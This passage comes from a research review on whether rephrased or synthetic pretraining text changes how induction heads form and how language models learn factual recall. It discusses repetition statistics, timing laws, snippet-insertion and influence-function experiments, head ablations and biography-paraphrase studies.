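They did matter at $P_A = 0.1$ and $P_B = 0.3$, just below the 0.37 that the boundary requires. At that setting, only the language with both Zipfian frequencies and categories produced induction heads. This makes sense if repetition is the main influence. Well above the boundary, copying helps prediction with any vocabulary, and well below it there is too little to copy, so a smaller influence can change the outcome only near the boundary.

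The role of dependence between neighbouring tokens is less certain. Models trained on languages without it formed no induction heads by the prefix-matching score, even at the highest level of repetition. Some of these models did show induction-like behaviour by other measures, including how often they correctly completed a repeated pair. Aoyama and colleagues could not explain why the measures disagreed.

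### Where natural text falls

The same team counted repetition in four natural corpora. The next table gives their averages for windows of 64 GPT-2 tokens. The last column shows the result of applying the fitted boundary to each corpus.

| Corpus | Frequency $P_A$ | Reliability $P_B$ | Reliability required by the boundary |
|---|---|---|---|
| CC-100 | 0.17 | 0.07 | 0.30 |
| FineWeb | 0.21 | 0.16 | 0.28 |
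| Dolma | 0.22 | 0.14 | 0.28 |
| The Pile | 0.34 | 0.35 | 0.23 |

Only the Pile is above the boundary. CC-100 has less than a quarter of the required reliability, but models trained on it with 64-token contexts did develop induction heads. The boundary therefore can't be used to predict from the average values of a natural or rephrased corpus whether induction heads will form.

Part of the discrepancy arises because only the second half of each artificial sequence contains repeats, so a nominal $P_A$ of 0.35 is about 0.17 over the whole sequence. Correcting for this lowers the requirement for CC-100 to about 0.23, which is still more than three times the corpus's actual reliability.

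A more important difference is probably that the artificial text repeats all tokens at the same rate. In natural text, the same token may follow a surname nearly every time, but this rarely happens after "the". A head could learn to copy after surnames and do little after "the", even when such repetition is unreliable on average. Aoyama and colleagues leave open whether a uniform rate is a sensible model of natural language.

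They also varied repetition in real web text by cutting it into windows and selecting windows so that a chosen share contained at least one repeated pair. When fewer windows had repeats, the prefix-matching scores rose more slowly and ended lower. At 30 percent, no induction heads emerged. This is better evidence for natural text than the fitted boundary, because the sentences remained intact.

Longer windows contain more repeats. At 1,024 tokens, frequency rises to 0.46 for CC-100 and 0.53 for FineWeb, and reliability rises to 0.14 and 0.29, respectively. Models trained on CC-100 with contexts of this length also developed induction heads. Text with similar repetition would therefore probably produce them too, whether a person or a model wrote it.

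### When the heads emerge

Repetition mainly affected how quickly the heads grew after they began to form. In the selected web text, it had no statistically significant effect on when they emerged. However, the correlation was −0.64 and the experiment had only a few settings, so it could have missed a moderate effect.

Batch size and context size had a much clearer effect on timing. Let $B$ be the number of sequences in each training update and $C$ the number of tokens in each sequence. Aoyama and colleagues fitted the following law for the number of training tokens at the emergence point:

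$$N = e^{13.26} \times B^{0.63} \times C^{0.38}$$

With a batch size of 512 and a context length of 1,024, the three factors are about 574,000, 50.9 and 13.9. Their product is about 0.4 billion tokens, or 776 updates. Three runs with these settings, differing only in random seed, averaged about 813 updates.

This agreement is a weak test, because one of the three runs was also used to fit the law. In a more informative cross-validation, the team repeatedly fitted the law to four-fifths of its 35 models, and the law explained between 77 and 93 percent of the variation in the remaining fifth. The models ranged from 50 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and size made no significant difference. However, all the models above 350 million parameters were existing Pythia models, which share one batch size and one context size.

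Context length and batch size have to be equal in the natural and rephrased arms. Otherwise, their effect on when induction heads emerge could be mistaken for an effect of the text. Suppose researchers use contexts of 512 tokens for a rephrased corpus, because its documents are short, and 2,048 for the natural one. The law predicts that heads will need about 1.7 times as many tokens to emerge in the natural arm, even if the texts are equally repetitive. A fourfold difference in batch size would change the number of tokens needed by a factor of about 2.4.

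Induction heads form at fairly consistent times in runs with the same settings. Across six combinations of batch and context size, the standard deviation between seeds was about 2 to 16 percent, so a twofold delay would stand out clearly.

Researchers must also define the emergence point the same way in each arm. Aoyama and colleagues use the first bend in the curve, where the score begins to rise. For Pythia's batch size of 1,024 and context length of 2,048, their law predicts emergence at about 0.8 billion tokens. Tigges and colleagues reported induction heads in the same model family soon after 2 billion. Different definitions, along with the wide gaps between Pythia's checkpoints, could account for much of the difference.

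A model whose induction heads form later isn't necessarily worse. When Aoyama and colleagues increased the batch size at a fixed number of training tokens, the heads formed after fewer updates. The final loss improved up to a batch size of 64 and then got worse, even though the heads kept forming earlier or after about the same number of updates.

The law contains no term for the training text. Most of the models used to derive it were trained on CC-100, and the Pythia models were trained on the Pile, so we can't tell from it whether the constant 13.26 would be different for rephrased text.

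### Is hierarchy necessary?

Rohweder, Dutta and Gurevych (2026) argue instead, in *Hierarchical Latent Structures in Data Generation Process Unify Mechanistic Phenomena across Scale*, that induction heads form because text has a hidden hierarchy. A document has a topic, the topic shapes its paragraphs, and each paragraph shapes its words. To predict the next word well, a model has to combine evidence about the topic from separate parts of the document.

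The first test used artificial sequences of 16 segments. In the hierarchical version, one hidden variable applies to the whole sequence and another applies to each segment. Every segment ends with the same cue token, followed by an answer token that depends on both variables. The flat version has no sequence-wide variable. In ten pairs of models, induction scores were consistently much higher with the hierarchical data than with the flat data, where they were close to zero.

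For a larger test, they trained two models with 17 million parameters on 10 billion tokens each. One learned from an artificial grammar with documents, sections, paragraphs and sentences, and the other from an n-gram process, which picks each token using only the few before it. Only the model trained on the grammar formed induction heads. They also tracked OLMo-1B, a much larger model trained on natural text, and its induction scores followed a similar course to those of the grammar model.

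In experiments by Aoyama and colleagues, models trained on Markov languages with no hidden topics still formed induction heads once the text repeated pairs often and reliably enough. This counts against Rohweder and colleagues' conclusion that hierarchy is necessary.

The hierarchical data may have worked because it was more repetitive. In the 16-segment sequences, the sequence-wide variable has 80 percent of the weight in choosing the answer token, so the same answers tend to follow the cue repeatedly, which makes induction useful for predicting them. Removing the variable makes these repeats less common. The two versions have the same overall token statistics, but Rohweder and colleagues don't report how often pairs repeat within a sequence.

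The larger test has the same problem. The grammar changes which words are common from one document to the next, so earlier words in a document help predict later ones. The n-gram process uses the same next-word probabilities in every document, so a model that has learned them gains nothing from words further back. An experiment that gave hierarchical and flat data equal $P_A$ and $P_B$ could separate the two explanations.

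Current evidence suggests that hierarchy is one way text gets the kind of repetition that helps induction heads form. Whether hierarchy or repetition is the better explanation, the expectations for synthetic pretraining data are similar. A rephrased page keeps the topic of its source, and a textbook chapter also has a topic, so neither resembles the n-gram data on which induction heads failed to form.

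The grammar experiment also shows that the timing law may not hold for other kinds of data. Induction scores rose at around 6,000 steps. With a batch of 1,024 sequences and a context of 512 tokens, that is about 3 billion tokens, compared with the 0.5 billion the law predicts. The delay could be due to the text, the vocabulary of only 1,000 tokens, or the different optimizer settings.

### What rewriting does to repetition

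Several teams have measured word frequencies in model-written text. In *How Do LLM-Generated Texts Impact Term-Based Retrieval Models?*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2025) used Llama-3-8B to rewrite human documents from eight datasets, including forum answers, web pages and scientific papers. They also used a ninth dataset that pairs human answers with ChatGPT's. The team measured how steeply word frequency falls with rank, separately for the 2,000 most common words and for the rest.

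Model-written text had a flatter rank-frequency slope than human text among common words in eight of the nine datasets, and a steeper slope among rarer words in all nine. It therefore spreads its use of common words more evenly and uses rare ones less. In one collection of forum answers, doubling the rank of a rarer word divides its frequency by about 3.1 in the human text and 3.6 in the rewrites. Llama 2 and Qwen2.5 changed the slopes in the same directions on the three datasets where they were tested, so the pattern is not specific to one generator.

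*How to Synthesize Text Data without Model Collapse?* (2024) describes a related loss of variety in synthetic text. Human text had a long tail of examples that Llama-3-8B predicted very poorly, and synthetic text lacked this tail. Synthetic text also overused certain short word sequences. In *Recycling the Web* (Nguyen, Li and colleagues, 2025), natural web text had the most distinct word pairs for its length, but the paper's own rewrites ranked second with nearly as many.

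We can infer little about induction heads from these results, because they describe whole corpora. A name that occurs five times in one document has the same corpus frequency as a name that occurs once in each of five documents, but only the first gives an induction head something to copy within a document. None of these three studies reports $P_A$ or $P_B$ for model-written text. The changes in word frequency alone would probably matter little, since Aoyama and colleagues found that the distribution's shape mattered only near the boundary.

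We can therefore only infer how rewriting changes repetition within a document, and the effect probably depends on the style of the rewrite. Encyclopedic rewriting is likely to lower $P_A$ because it removes duplicated menu text and product names, and because models use a wider range of synonyms than people do, as Huang and colleagues found. For example, a rewrite that calls the Harrow Street bridge "the crossing" on second mention has one fewer repeated phrase.

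Question-and-answer rewriting is likely to have the opposite effect. An answer often reuses the wording of its question, as in "How old is the lifting gear? The lifting gear is from 1931." This raises both frequency and reliability. Maini and colleagues found that their question-and-answer corpus had an unusually low ratio of distinct words to total words, which fits this prediction, although they measured the ratio across a sample of documents and not within context windows.

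However, high reliability doesn't always favour induction heads. Template phrases, such as "Question" followed by a colon, raise $P_B$ every time they recur, even though a model can store them in its weights. To estimate how much a corpus favours induction heads, researchers would need to discount pairs that are common throughout the corpus and focus on pairs that recur mainly within one document.

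Comparisons of natural and rewritten text would also need to use the same tokenizer for all the texts. For CC-100 at 1,024 tokens, reliability is 0.12 with Llama 3's tokenizer and 0.17 with T5's, which has a smaller vocabulary and splits words into more pieces. Changing the tokenizer could therefore affect reliability more than rewriting the text does.

These findings suggest that models trained on rephrased text will develop induction heads. Even if rewriting halved FineWeb's reliability at 1,024 tokens, from 0.29 to about 0.15, it would still be slightly higher than that of CC-100, and models trained on CC-100 form these heads. With equal batch and context sizes, the heads should also begin to form at about the same time as in models trained on natural text. They are more likely to differ in how fast they grow and how strong they become, with encyclopedic rewrites giving weaker heads than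 question-and-answer rewrites. If heads began to form much later in a rephrased arm whose $P_A$ and $P_B$ matched the natural arm's, the repetition of adjacent tokens could not explain the delay.

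## Pretraining runs that add or remove text and then measure induction heads

Most of the experiments on repetition used artificial sequences. Two other studies changed part of a natural pretraining corpus and measured the induction heads that formed. Sabry and Belz (2025), in *Induction Signatures Are Not Enough*, added snippets of copied tokens. Chen, Luo and Pan (2026), in *Mechanistic Data Attribution*, deleted or duplicated the natural samples that seemed to strengthen induction heads most. (They are not the team behind *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, whose first author is also a Chen.)

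These two studies are the closest available experiments because they change the training text of otherwise identical models and then examine the models' internal mechanisms, although neither used rephrased text. They also show that a model can have strong induction heads without depending on them much.

### Copied snippets in a natural corpus

Sabry and Belz call their method Bi-Induct. One arm gets snippets made of 20 random tokens, a space, and the same 20 tokens again. With five tokens, a snippet would read A B C D E, A B C D E. An induction head can predict almost all of the second copy. A second arm gets snippets of the same length in which the second copy is reversed, such as A B C D E, E D C B A. A third, "balanced" arm gets either kind with equal probability, and the baseline arm trains only on natural text.

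The natural text is the Pile with duplicates removed. The models have 0.13, 0.5 and 1 billion parameters and train on about 20 tokens per parameter, so the smallest trains on 2.6 billion tokens and the largest on about 20 billion. Models of the same size use the same number of training operations across conditions, and the results are averages over three seeds.

Snippets are most frequent at the start of training. After $t$ natural tokens, the probability that a snippet precedes the next natural example is

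$$m(t) = \max\{m_0(1 - t/T_a),\,0\}$$

where $m_0$ is 0.5 and $T_a$ is the full token budget. Half of the natural examples therefore come with a snippet at first, a quarter do midway through, and none do at the end.

It is less clear how much natural text the snippets displaced. A snippet has 41 tokens and a training sequence has 1,024, so snippets that shared sequences with natural text would take up only about 1 percent of the training tokens. But Sabry and Belz chose not to take advantage of the compute that such packing would save. If each snippet used up a whole sequence, the snippets would have taken between a fifth and a quarter of the training compute. Sabry and Belz acknowledge that the missing natural text may explain some of the results.

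The table gives perplexity on unseen text from the Pile (lower is better) and average accuracy on 19 simple function tasks. In each task, the prompt contains ten examples of a rule, such as capitalising a word or picking the first item in a list, and the model must apply the rule to a new input.

| Training text | Perplexity, 0.13B | Perplexity, 0.5B | Perplexity, 1B | Function tasks, 0.13B | Function tasks, 0.5B | Function tasks, 1B |
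|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural only | 21.8 | 16.0 | 14.1 | 5.3% | 9.6% | 20.0% |
| With copied snippets | 25.8 | 17.9 | 14.9 | 4.1% | 7.8% | 15.2% |
| With reversed snippets | 26.2 | 18.2 | 14.9 | 3.8% | 8.4% | 14.7% |
| With both kinds | 26.2 | 18.2 | 14.9 | 5.2% | 10.4% | 14.9% |

Snippets made every model worse at predicting natural text, though the gap between the natural and copied-snippet arms shrank from 18 percent at the smallest size to 6 percent at the largest. On the function tasks, the natural arm had a clear lead only at 1 billion parameters. Nearly three-quarters of its lead over the copied-snippet arm came from four of the 19 tasks, two involving capitalisation and two involving picking the first item in a list.

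Snippets made little difference on 14 standard benchmarks with three worked examples in the prompt. The 1-billion-parameter models averaged between 23.6 and 24.3 percent. This is weak evidence about the effect of snippets, because the models were close to guessing on many of these tests. The natural model scored 27.7 percent on MMLU, where guessing would score 25 percent, and 49.8 percent on Winogrande, where guessing would score 50 percent.

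At 1 billion parameters, the arm with reversed snippets had the same perplexity as the copied-snippet arm and almost the same score on the function tasks. Training on forward copying is therefore unlikely to be why the copied-snippet arm did worse than the natural one. The loss of natural text, or the training on random tokens, is a more likely cause.

### Where the induction heads appeared

Sabry and Belz conclude that Bi-Induct reliably increases induction-head activity, but their measurements support this only for the two smaller model sizes. They scored each head's attention on repeated spans of 500 random tokens, much longer than the training snippets, and kept the highest-scoring head in each layer. With snippets, strong heads appeared about three layers earlier in the 0.13-billion-parameter model and two layers earlier in the 0.5-billion one. The number of selected heads with a positive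 score was also higher with snippets, at 5 instead of 3 in the 0.13-billion model and 8 instead of 7 in the 0.5-billion one. These counts use the best-performing snippet arm at each size.

At 1 billion parameters, the result was the opposite. The natural model had strong heads in earlier layers than any snippet model did, and 12 of its selected heads had a positive score, compared with 6 in the copied-snippet model.

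Adding more snippets didn't help either. In a trial with the smallest model, training started with a snippet before every natural example. Perplexity rose to 31.4, and only one head scored above 0.5, compared with two in the natural model. Reversed snippets never produced heads that copy backwards, and scores for backward copying stayed at or below about 0.04 at every model size.

"Earlier" in these results means closer to the input, not sooner in training. Sabry and Belz measured heads only at the end of each run, so they can't tell whether the snippets made induction heads form sooner. With a batch of 64 sequences and a context of 1,024 tokens, the timing law from Aoyama and colleagues predicts that induction heads begin to form after about 0.11 billion tokens. That is 4 percent of the way through the smallest model's run and about half a percent of the way through the largest model's.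 If the law holds here, more than 90 percent of the snippets arrived after the heads had started to form, which was probably too late to make them form sooner.

The paper's descriptions of the 1-billion-parameter natural model are also hard to reconcile. In one place it describes the model's induction activity as "broader" than that of the snippet models, which fits the count of 12 heads against 6. In another it describes the activity as more concentrated, with a small subset of heads dominating. Both could be true if the model has one very strong head and many weak ones. But the team then uses concentration to explain why removing the best heads harms the natural model most, and a count of 12 doesn't support that explanation. The team defines concentration as the share of a layer's total induction score that belongs to its top heads. Comparing this share across the arms would help settle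 the question.

### Visible heads and heads that a model relies on

A high attention score doesn't guarantee causal reliance, which Sabry and Belz describe as a mechanism being "load-bearing".

*Reading Without a Reader* (2026) examined eight existing models, in which the best induction head had a prefix-matching score between 0.87 and 0.98. The study disabled that head in each model and compared the damage to copying with the damage from disabling each of 24 random heads. The effect stood out in OPT-125M, Pythia-160M and Pythia-410M, but it was weak or not statistically significant in the GPT-2 models, so a high prefix-matching score did not guarantee that copying depended on the head.

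GPT-2 may have other induction heads that take over when one is disabled, so the test shows that it relies weakly on a single head but may understate its reliance on induction overall. The feed-forward part of the same layer also mattered, and in Pythia-70M disabling it did more damage than disabling the head (2.16 compared with 1.41 on the study's measure).

Sabry and Belz ran a similar test on their own models. They set the output of the top 2 percent of induction heads in each layer (at least one head per layer) to zero and measured accuracy on the function tasks, then repeated this with the same number of random heads. The table gives the percentage change in accuracy. The last column subtracts the effect of the random heads, so a larger number means greater reliance on induction heads.

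| Model size | Training text | Induction heads removed | Random heads removed | Extra loss from removing induction heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.13B | Natural only | −22.6% | +17.0% | 39.6 points |
| 0.13B | With copied snippets | −4.9% | +7.3% | 12.2 points |
| 0.13B | With reversed snippets | −5.3% | +5.3% | 10.6 points |
| 0.13B | With both kinds | −19.2% | 0.0% | 19.2 points |
| 0.5B | Natural only | −14.6% | −4.2% | 10.4 points |
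| 0.5B | With copied snippets | −10.3% | +3.8% | 14.1 points |
| 0.5B | With reversed snippets | −8.3% | −1.2% | 7.1 points |
| 0.5B | With both kinds | −12.5% | 0.0% | 12.5 points |
| 1B | Natural only | −19.5% | −4.0% | 15.5 points |
| 1B | With copied snippets | −14.5% | −2.6% | 11.9 points |
| 1B | With reversed snippets | −12.9% | +0.7% | 13.6 points |
| 1B | With both kinds | −8.7% | −4.0% | 4.7 points |

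The team's main claim is that models trained only on natural text rely most on their induction heads. The raw drops support this at every size. But subtracting the random-head control changes the order at 0.5 billion parameters, where the copied-snippet arm has the largest drop (14.1 points), followed by the balanced arm (12.5) and the natural arm (10.4).

The largest difference, at 0.13 billion parameters, is also the least trustworthy. It includes a 17 percent gain from removing random heads, which shouldn't make a model better at a task. The gain looks large because accuracy started at only 5.3 percent, so the increase was just 0.9 of a percentage point. These small models were also barely learning from the examples in the prompt. Shuffling the answers in those examples left the natural model's accuracy at 5.4 percent, about the same as before.

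At 0.5 billion parameters, the extra loss of accuracy was 1.0 percentage points for the natural arm, 1.1 for the copied-snippet arm and 1.3 for the balanced arm. These differences are too small to rank the arms. At 1 billion parameters, the extra loss was 3.1 points for the natural arm, 2.0 for the reversed-snippet arm, 1.8 for the copied-snippet arm and 0.7 for the balanced arm. The claim therefore has reasonable support at one of the three sizes.

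Sabry and Belz don't describe drawing several random control sets for each model, so one unlucky draw, like the one in *Spectral Probe-Circuits*, could change the ranking.

The ablation also removes fewer induction heads than its name suggests. These models have 12, 16 or 24 heads per layer, so "the top 2 percent" always means one head per layer. In the smallest model trained on natural text, only 3 of the 12 removed heads had a positive induction score. If a layer contains two good induction heads, the ablation leaves the second in place, where it can still perform induction.

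The team suggests that the drops are smaller because training on early snippets produces several induction heads, which persist as backups. If so, the snippet models might rely on induction just as much as the natural model but spread it over more heads. Removing induction heads one after another until the model can no longer copy would distinguish this from weaker reliance on induction overall.

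### How influence functions find the samples behind a head

Chen and colleagues worked in the other direction. They started from an induction head that had formed and looked for the training samples that contributed most to it. They used four Pythia models with 14, 31, 70 and 160 million parameters, and followed three steps:

1. They trained each model with the original Pythia settings, saved it often, and identified the period when one strong induction head's prefix-matching score rose from about 0.1 to between 0.4 and 0.5.
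2. They estimated how much each training sample from this period strengthened the head.
3. They retrained the model with the highest-ranked samples deleted or duplicated, keeping the seed and data order the same.

The second step uses an influence function, which estimates how a model would change if one training sample counted slightly more. For a sample $z$, the influence on the head is

$$I(z) = -\nabla f^{\top} H^{-1}\,\nabla \mathcal{L}(z)$$

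Here $\mathcal{L}(z)$ is the loss on the sample $z$, and $f$ measures how much the head raises the logit of the correct next token in repeated random sequences. $H$ contains the second derivatives of the training loss, which describe its curvature, and $\nabla$ denotes derivatives with respect to the head's weights. Counting $z$ more heavily in the training loss moves the head's weights in the direction $-H^{-1}\nabla\mathcal{L}(z)$, and multiplying by $\nabla f$ gives the resulting change in $f$.

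Suppose a head had only two weights, with curvatures of 1 and 4, and that $\nabla f = (1, 2)$. A sample with $\nabla\mathcal{L}(z) = (-3, -2)$ moves the weights in the direction $(3, 0.5)$, so its influence is $1 \times 3 + 2 \times 0.5 = 4$ and it strengthens the head. A sample with the larger gradient $(2, -4)$ moves them in the direction $(-2, 1)$, so its influence is 0. A sample that is hard to predict therefore doesn't always get a high score.

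Real heads have too many weights to calculate $H^{-1}$ exactly, so the team approximated it and considered only the weights of the chosen head. Restricting the calculation to one head leaves out indirect effects, such as when a sample strengthens the earlier head that the induction head depends on.

For each model, they scored between 0.8 and 1.2 million samples and selected roughly the top 10 percent. To delete a sample, they prevented it from updating the weights. To duplicate samples, they inserted extra copies at a chosen point in training. As a control, they deleted or inserted the same number of randomly chosen samples.

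### What deletion and duplication do

Deleting the selected samples delayed or suppressed the rise in induction scores, while duplicating them sped it up. The random controls had little effect. Models with deleted and duplicated samples eventually reached similar scores, so the selected samples mainly changed how quickly the heads formed.

Many of the highest-ranked samples were very repetitive documents in LaTeX, a markup language for scientific papers, or XML, a format that labels data with tags. One XML file stored a list of colour settings as long encoded strings that largely repeated each other. Other samples contained program code or database rows, and one contained only the letters "Aczg" repeated over and over. Developers would filter out much of this text as noise, but training on it appears to help induction heads develop.

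Repeated token pairs don't explain the whole effect. Chen and colleagues built a control set that matched the samples chosen by influence in repeated pairs and triples and also accounted for entropy (unpredictability) and subject area. Inserting the control set had a weaker effect than inserting the chosen samples. A boundary based only on how often pairs repeat, like the one Aoyama and colleagues fitted, can therefore miss part of what makes a text useful for induction.

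However, no particular sample was necessary. When the team masked 95 percent of the samples during the critical period in Pythia-14M, induction scores still rose noticeably. Replacing samples from that period with high-influence samples from other stages of training worked about as well. The team concludes that induction heads form through steady accumulation, and that repetitive samples speed this up by providing more training on induction per token.

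The influence scores should be read with some caution, because a sample's influence can change during training and even reverse, as Lee, Smith and colleagues (2025) show in *Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution*. In a small network that learned to classify living things, the example "dog" helped with "sparrow" while the network was learning to separate animals from plants, but made "sparrow" harder to learn later, when the network was learning to separate mammals from birds. Lee, Smith and colleagues also found sudden changes in influence in language models, for tokens that form induction patterns.

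This doesn't contradict the finding that high-influence samples occur evenly throughout training. The procedure Chen and colleagues describe scores samples using one set of model weights, so the even spread shows where useful samples occur in the data, not whether each would be equally useful at any time. The deletion and duplication results are more reliable than the scores, because retraining tests the selected samples directly.

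A single head's score can misrepresent induction in the whole model. In Pythia-160M, changing the data weakened some heads and strengthened others. One head's induction score fell by 0.26, so a researcher who tracked only that head would conclude that induction had weakened, even if the model could copy as well as before.

### Generated data with the same patterns

Chen and colleagues also tested whether generated data could have the same effect. They took the 2,000 most influential samples for Pythia-14M and asked the language model DeepSeek-V3 to describe their structure while ignoring their meaning. This produced about 900 different templates. DeepSeek-V3 then wrote a Python program for each template, and the programs generated the training samples.

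The team inserted between 10,000 and 100,000 of these samples during the period when induction heads form. By the end of that period, induction scores were between 10 and 16 percent higher than in ordinary training at all four model sizes. In Pythia-70M, for example, the score was 0.352, compared with 0.304 in ordinary training. Because the comparison took place while the heads were still forming, it shows that they developed faster, but not necessarily that they would be stronger at the end of a full run.

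Templates from Pythia-14M raised the score of Pythia-160M by 9.8 percent, while templates from Pythia-160M itself raised it by 2.6 percent. The team sees this as evidence that similar patterns help models of different sizes. The results table does not report variation between seeds, so it is hard to tell how reliable the difference is.

The generated data worked better than the selected natural samples when up to 50,000 samples were inserted, but worse at 100,000. Chen and colleagues think the generated data ran out of variety because its programs can produce only a limited number of patterns. The Hugging Face team found a similar problem, template collapse, in rephrased text.

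### In-context learning

The two studies seem to disagree about whether stronger induction heads make a model better at using its context. Chen and colleagues found that deleting the selected samples made in-context learning worse and duplicating them made it better. Sabry and Belz found no consistent gain from snippets, even at the sizes where snippets increased induction activity.

Part of the disagreement comes from how the studies measured in-context learning. Olsson and colleagues distinguish two meanings of the term: learning a task from a few examples in the prompt, and the general fall in loss as a document goes on. They preferred the second because it doesn't depend on a choice of tasks. Sabry and Belz tested learning from examples, while Chen and colleagues measured the fall in loss on Wikipedia articles. Names and phrases recur in these articles, so a model can do better on this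 measure just by copying more.

Chen and colleagues' experiment shows that the selected samples affect both induction heads and in-context learning. This is weaker than their claim of direct causal evidence that induction heads drive in-context learning. Repetitive files could also train other heads or feed-forward layers to use context, and those components might account for some of the improvement. The team acknowledges that hidden common causes are possible. A more direct test would be to disable the induction heads in each retrained model and check whether the difference in in-context learning disappears.

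### Timing, endpoint and reliance

The data affected timing most clearly of the four senses of sameness. Deleting or duplicating selected samples, at most about a tenth of the total, changed how fast induction heads formed, but doing the same to an equal number of random samples did not. Sabry and Belz measured only finished models, so they provide no evidence on timing.

Scores converged in the Pythia experiments but not in the 1-billion-parameter Bi-Induct models, where the natural arm had more heads with a positive score. The main analysis of Pythia-14M ended after 2,000 steps, or about 4 billion tokens, which is just over 1 percent of a full Pythia run, so convergence at that point doesn't rule out later differences. The Bi-Induct models completed their planned training, but the snippets displaced natural text for most of it, and the largest model is over six times the size of Pythia-160M.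 Several things could therefore explain the different results.

The evidence is least certain on how much models rely on induction heads. Chen and colleagues disabled the main induction head in Pythia-14M and measured how far the logit of the correct token fell. It fell further in models with higher prefix-matching scores, so in this case the head did contribute to the prediction. But the test sequences were random tokens with a repeated pattern, which a model can hardly predict except by copying, so the result doesn't show how much the model depends on the head for ordinary text. The Bi-Induct ablations address that question more directly, but only the 1-billion-parameter results suggest that training on natural text leads to greater reliance.

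### Why the results may not carry over to rephrased prose

Rephrased prose repeats itself differently from the text in either study. When a rewritten article uses synonyms, it repeats ideas without repeating the same tokens. Bi-Induct snippets are meaningless and repeat exactly, and the Pythia samples are mostly patterned files.

Models may handle these cases with different heads. *The Dual-Route Model of Induction* (Feucht, Todd and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes token-level induction heads, which copy individual tokens, from concept-level ones, which copy whole words or other meaningful units. When the researchers disabled the token-level heads, models paraphrased text they would otherwise have copied exactly. The concept-level heads worked independently of the token-level ones and also supported word-by-word translation. If rephrased text gives models less practice at exact copying but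 as much practice at reusing earlier ideas, it might weaken only the token-level heads. Tests on random tokens would then overstate how much rephrasing affects a model's use of context.

The deletion experiment most closely resembles rephrasing a web crawl. Encyclopedia-style rewriting probably removes some of the repetitive text that speeds up the growth of induction heads. This again suggests that induction heads would grow more slowly in a model trained only on such rewrites, but reach similar scores later. The prediction is tentative because deletion left the remaining natural documents intact, while rephrasing changes every document.

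The studies also can't separate the effect of the added text from the effect of having less natural text in the mix. *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying* (2025) avoids this problem by training its HAPAX model on ordinary text and omitting from the loss every token that a model could predict by copying what followed an earlier matching pair of tokens. The omitted tokens made up 31.7 percent of the training tokens (13.2 billion of 41.7 billion). The model still receives them as context, so the experiment reduces the reward for copying while leaving the text unchanged.

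The same rule could help compare a natural corpus with its rephrased version. The difference between the number of tokens the rule would leave out of each would show how much practice at exact copying a model loses or gains when another model rewrites its training text.

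## Factual recall, paraphrase and memorization

Rewriting a corpus should affect factual recall more directly than it affects induction heads. It can change how many different wordings of a fact the model sees, whereas it affects induction heads only by changing how the text repeats.

Whether adding rewritten text changes the number of wordings per fact depends on the training mix. A web page and one rewrite of it give a fact in two wordings, while either one alone gives it in one. Experiments on paraphrase therefore apply most directly to corpora that keep the original pages or include several rewrites of each.

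### The biography experiments

In *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu and Li (2023) tested how much the number of wordings matters, using biographies of 100,000 invented people. Each biography gives the person's birth date, birth city, university, major, employer and work city in one sentence each, and a program writes each sentence from one of about 50 templates. In the basic dataset, every person has one biography, the sentences always come in the same order, and the full name appears only in the first sentence.

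They trained small GPT-2-style models from scratch on all the biographies. They then fine-tuned the models on questions and answers about half of the people, such as "What is the birth city of Anya Briar Forger?", and tested them on the same kinds of question about the other half. The training data included biographies of these people but no questions about them, so the models could answer only by retrieving what they had learned from the biographies.

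With one biography per person, a model predicted the first token of the attributes in its training text with over 99 percent accuracy but answered only 9.7 percent of the held-out questions correctly. It did best on birth dates (33 percent), which always came first after the name. Larger models and more training didn't solve the problem. A model with 682 million parameters still failed after seeing each person 1,350 times.

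Varying the biographies did solve it:

| Biographies in the training text | Correct answers about held-out people |
|---|---|
| One per person, in a fixed order | 9.7% |
| One per person, in a random order | 4.4% |
| Five per person, with different wordings in the same order | 41% |
| Five per person, with the same sentences in different orders | 70% |
| Five per person, with different wordings and orders | 96.6% |

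Reordering sentences helped more than rewording them, so a generator model that rewords the source but keeps its sentence order might provide only part of the benefit.

Allen-Zhu and Li also included the questions about half of the people in the pretraining data, where questions made up 80 percent of the entries. Accuracy on questions about the other half then reached 86.6 percent with only one biography per person. This suggests that rephrasing text as questions and answers could help recall in a different way from encyclopedic rephrasing, although a real corpus would contain a much smaller share of questions.

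When only some people had several varied biographies, accuracy also rose for the others. A natural corpus contains many descriptions of famous people, so a model trained on it may learn to recall facts about an obscure person from a single page. The gain from rephrasing a web crawl is therefore probably smaller than the jump from 9.7 to 96.6 percent.

### Where a model stores an attribute

To explain these results, Allen-Zhu and Li tested how early in a biography each attribute can be predicted from the model's internal state. They froze the model, apart from a small adjustment to its token embeddings, and trained linear classifiers to predict all six attributes from the last layer's vector at each position just before an attribute. If a classifier can identify the employer right after "Anya Briar Forger", the model has linked the employer to the name.

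With one biography per person, accuracy for the employer stayed at about 2 percent until the token just before the employer's name, where accuracy rose to almost 100 percent. With five varied and shuffled biographies per person, accuracy was almost 100 percent for every attribute at the first position tested, before any attribute had appeared.

The first model seems to have learned that someone born on October 2, 1996 in Princeton who studied communications at MIT works at Meta. A question that gives only the name leaves out most of what the model needs to retrieve the employer. In another dataset, the employer always came before the work city, although most of the other text varied. Classifiers predicted the work city much better once the employer had appeared. Encyclopedia entries often present facts in a standard order, so rewriting many pages in that style could create similar links.

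In the standard account of recall, early feed-forward layers first add a subject's attributes at its last token. The probes suggest that a model can predict its training text almost perfectly without this stage, so the standard mechanism may form only when the training text is varied enough. Probes can't show that the model uses the information they detect, but accuracy on held-out questions generally rose when attributes became readable earlier in the text.

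### Pretrained models and new facts

Models already trained on a large natural corpus can fail at a different stage. In *Learning a Fact Is Not Learning How to Retrieve It*, Jang, Kim and Lee (2026) gave two copies of Pythia-410M two rounds of further training. In the first round, one copy saw 1,000 invented countries and their capitals only in statements such as "The capital of A is B". The other copy also saw them in four more forms, including questions and commands. In the second round, both copies learned 1,000 new capitals from statements alone.

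Both copies completed the new statements correctly more than 99 percent of the time. Neither had seen the prompt "- Capital of X:" in training. The statement-only copy never completed it with the right capital, while the other copy did so 97.7 percent of the time. The first round of training also helped when its facts were false or weren't about capitals. Training on lines of the form "Capital of A: B" with wrong capitals raised average accuracy on two unfamiliar prompts from 1.2 to 68.1 percent, and training on currencies raised it to 94.4 percent.

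Reworded statements barely helped. At 5 percent exposure, they gave 0.3 percent accuracy on the list prompt, while the same amount of practice with other forms gave 38.1 percent. Even the copy of the model trained on all five forms reached only 22.7 percent on the prompt "X capital:".

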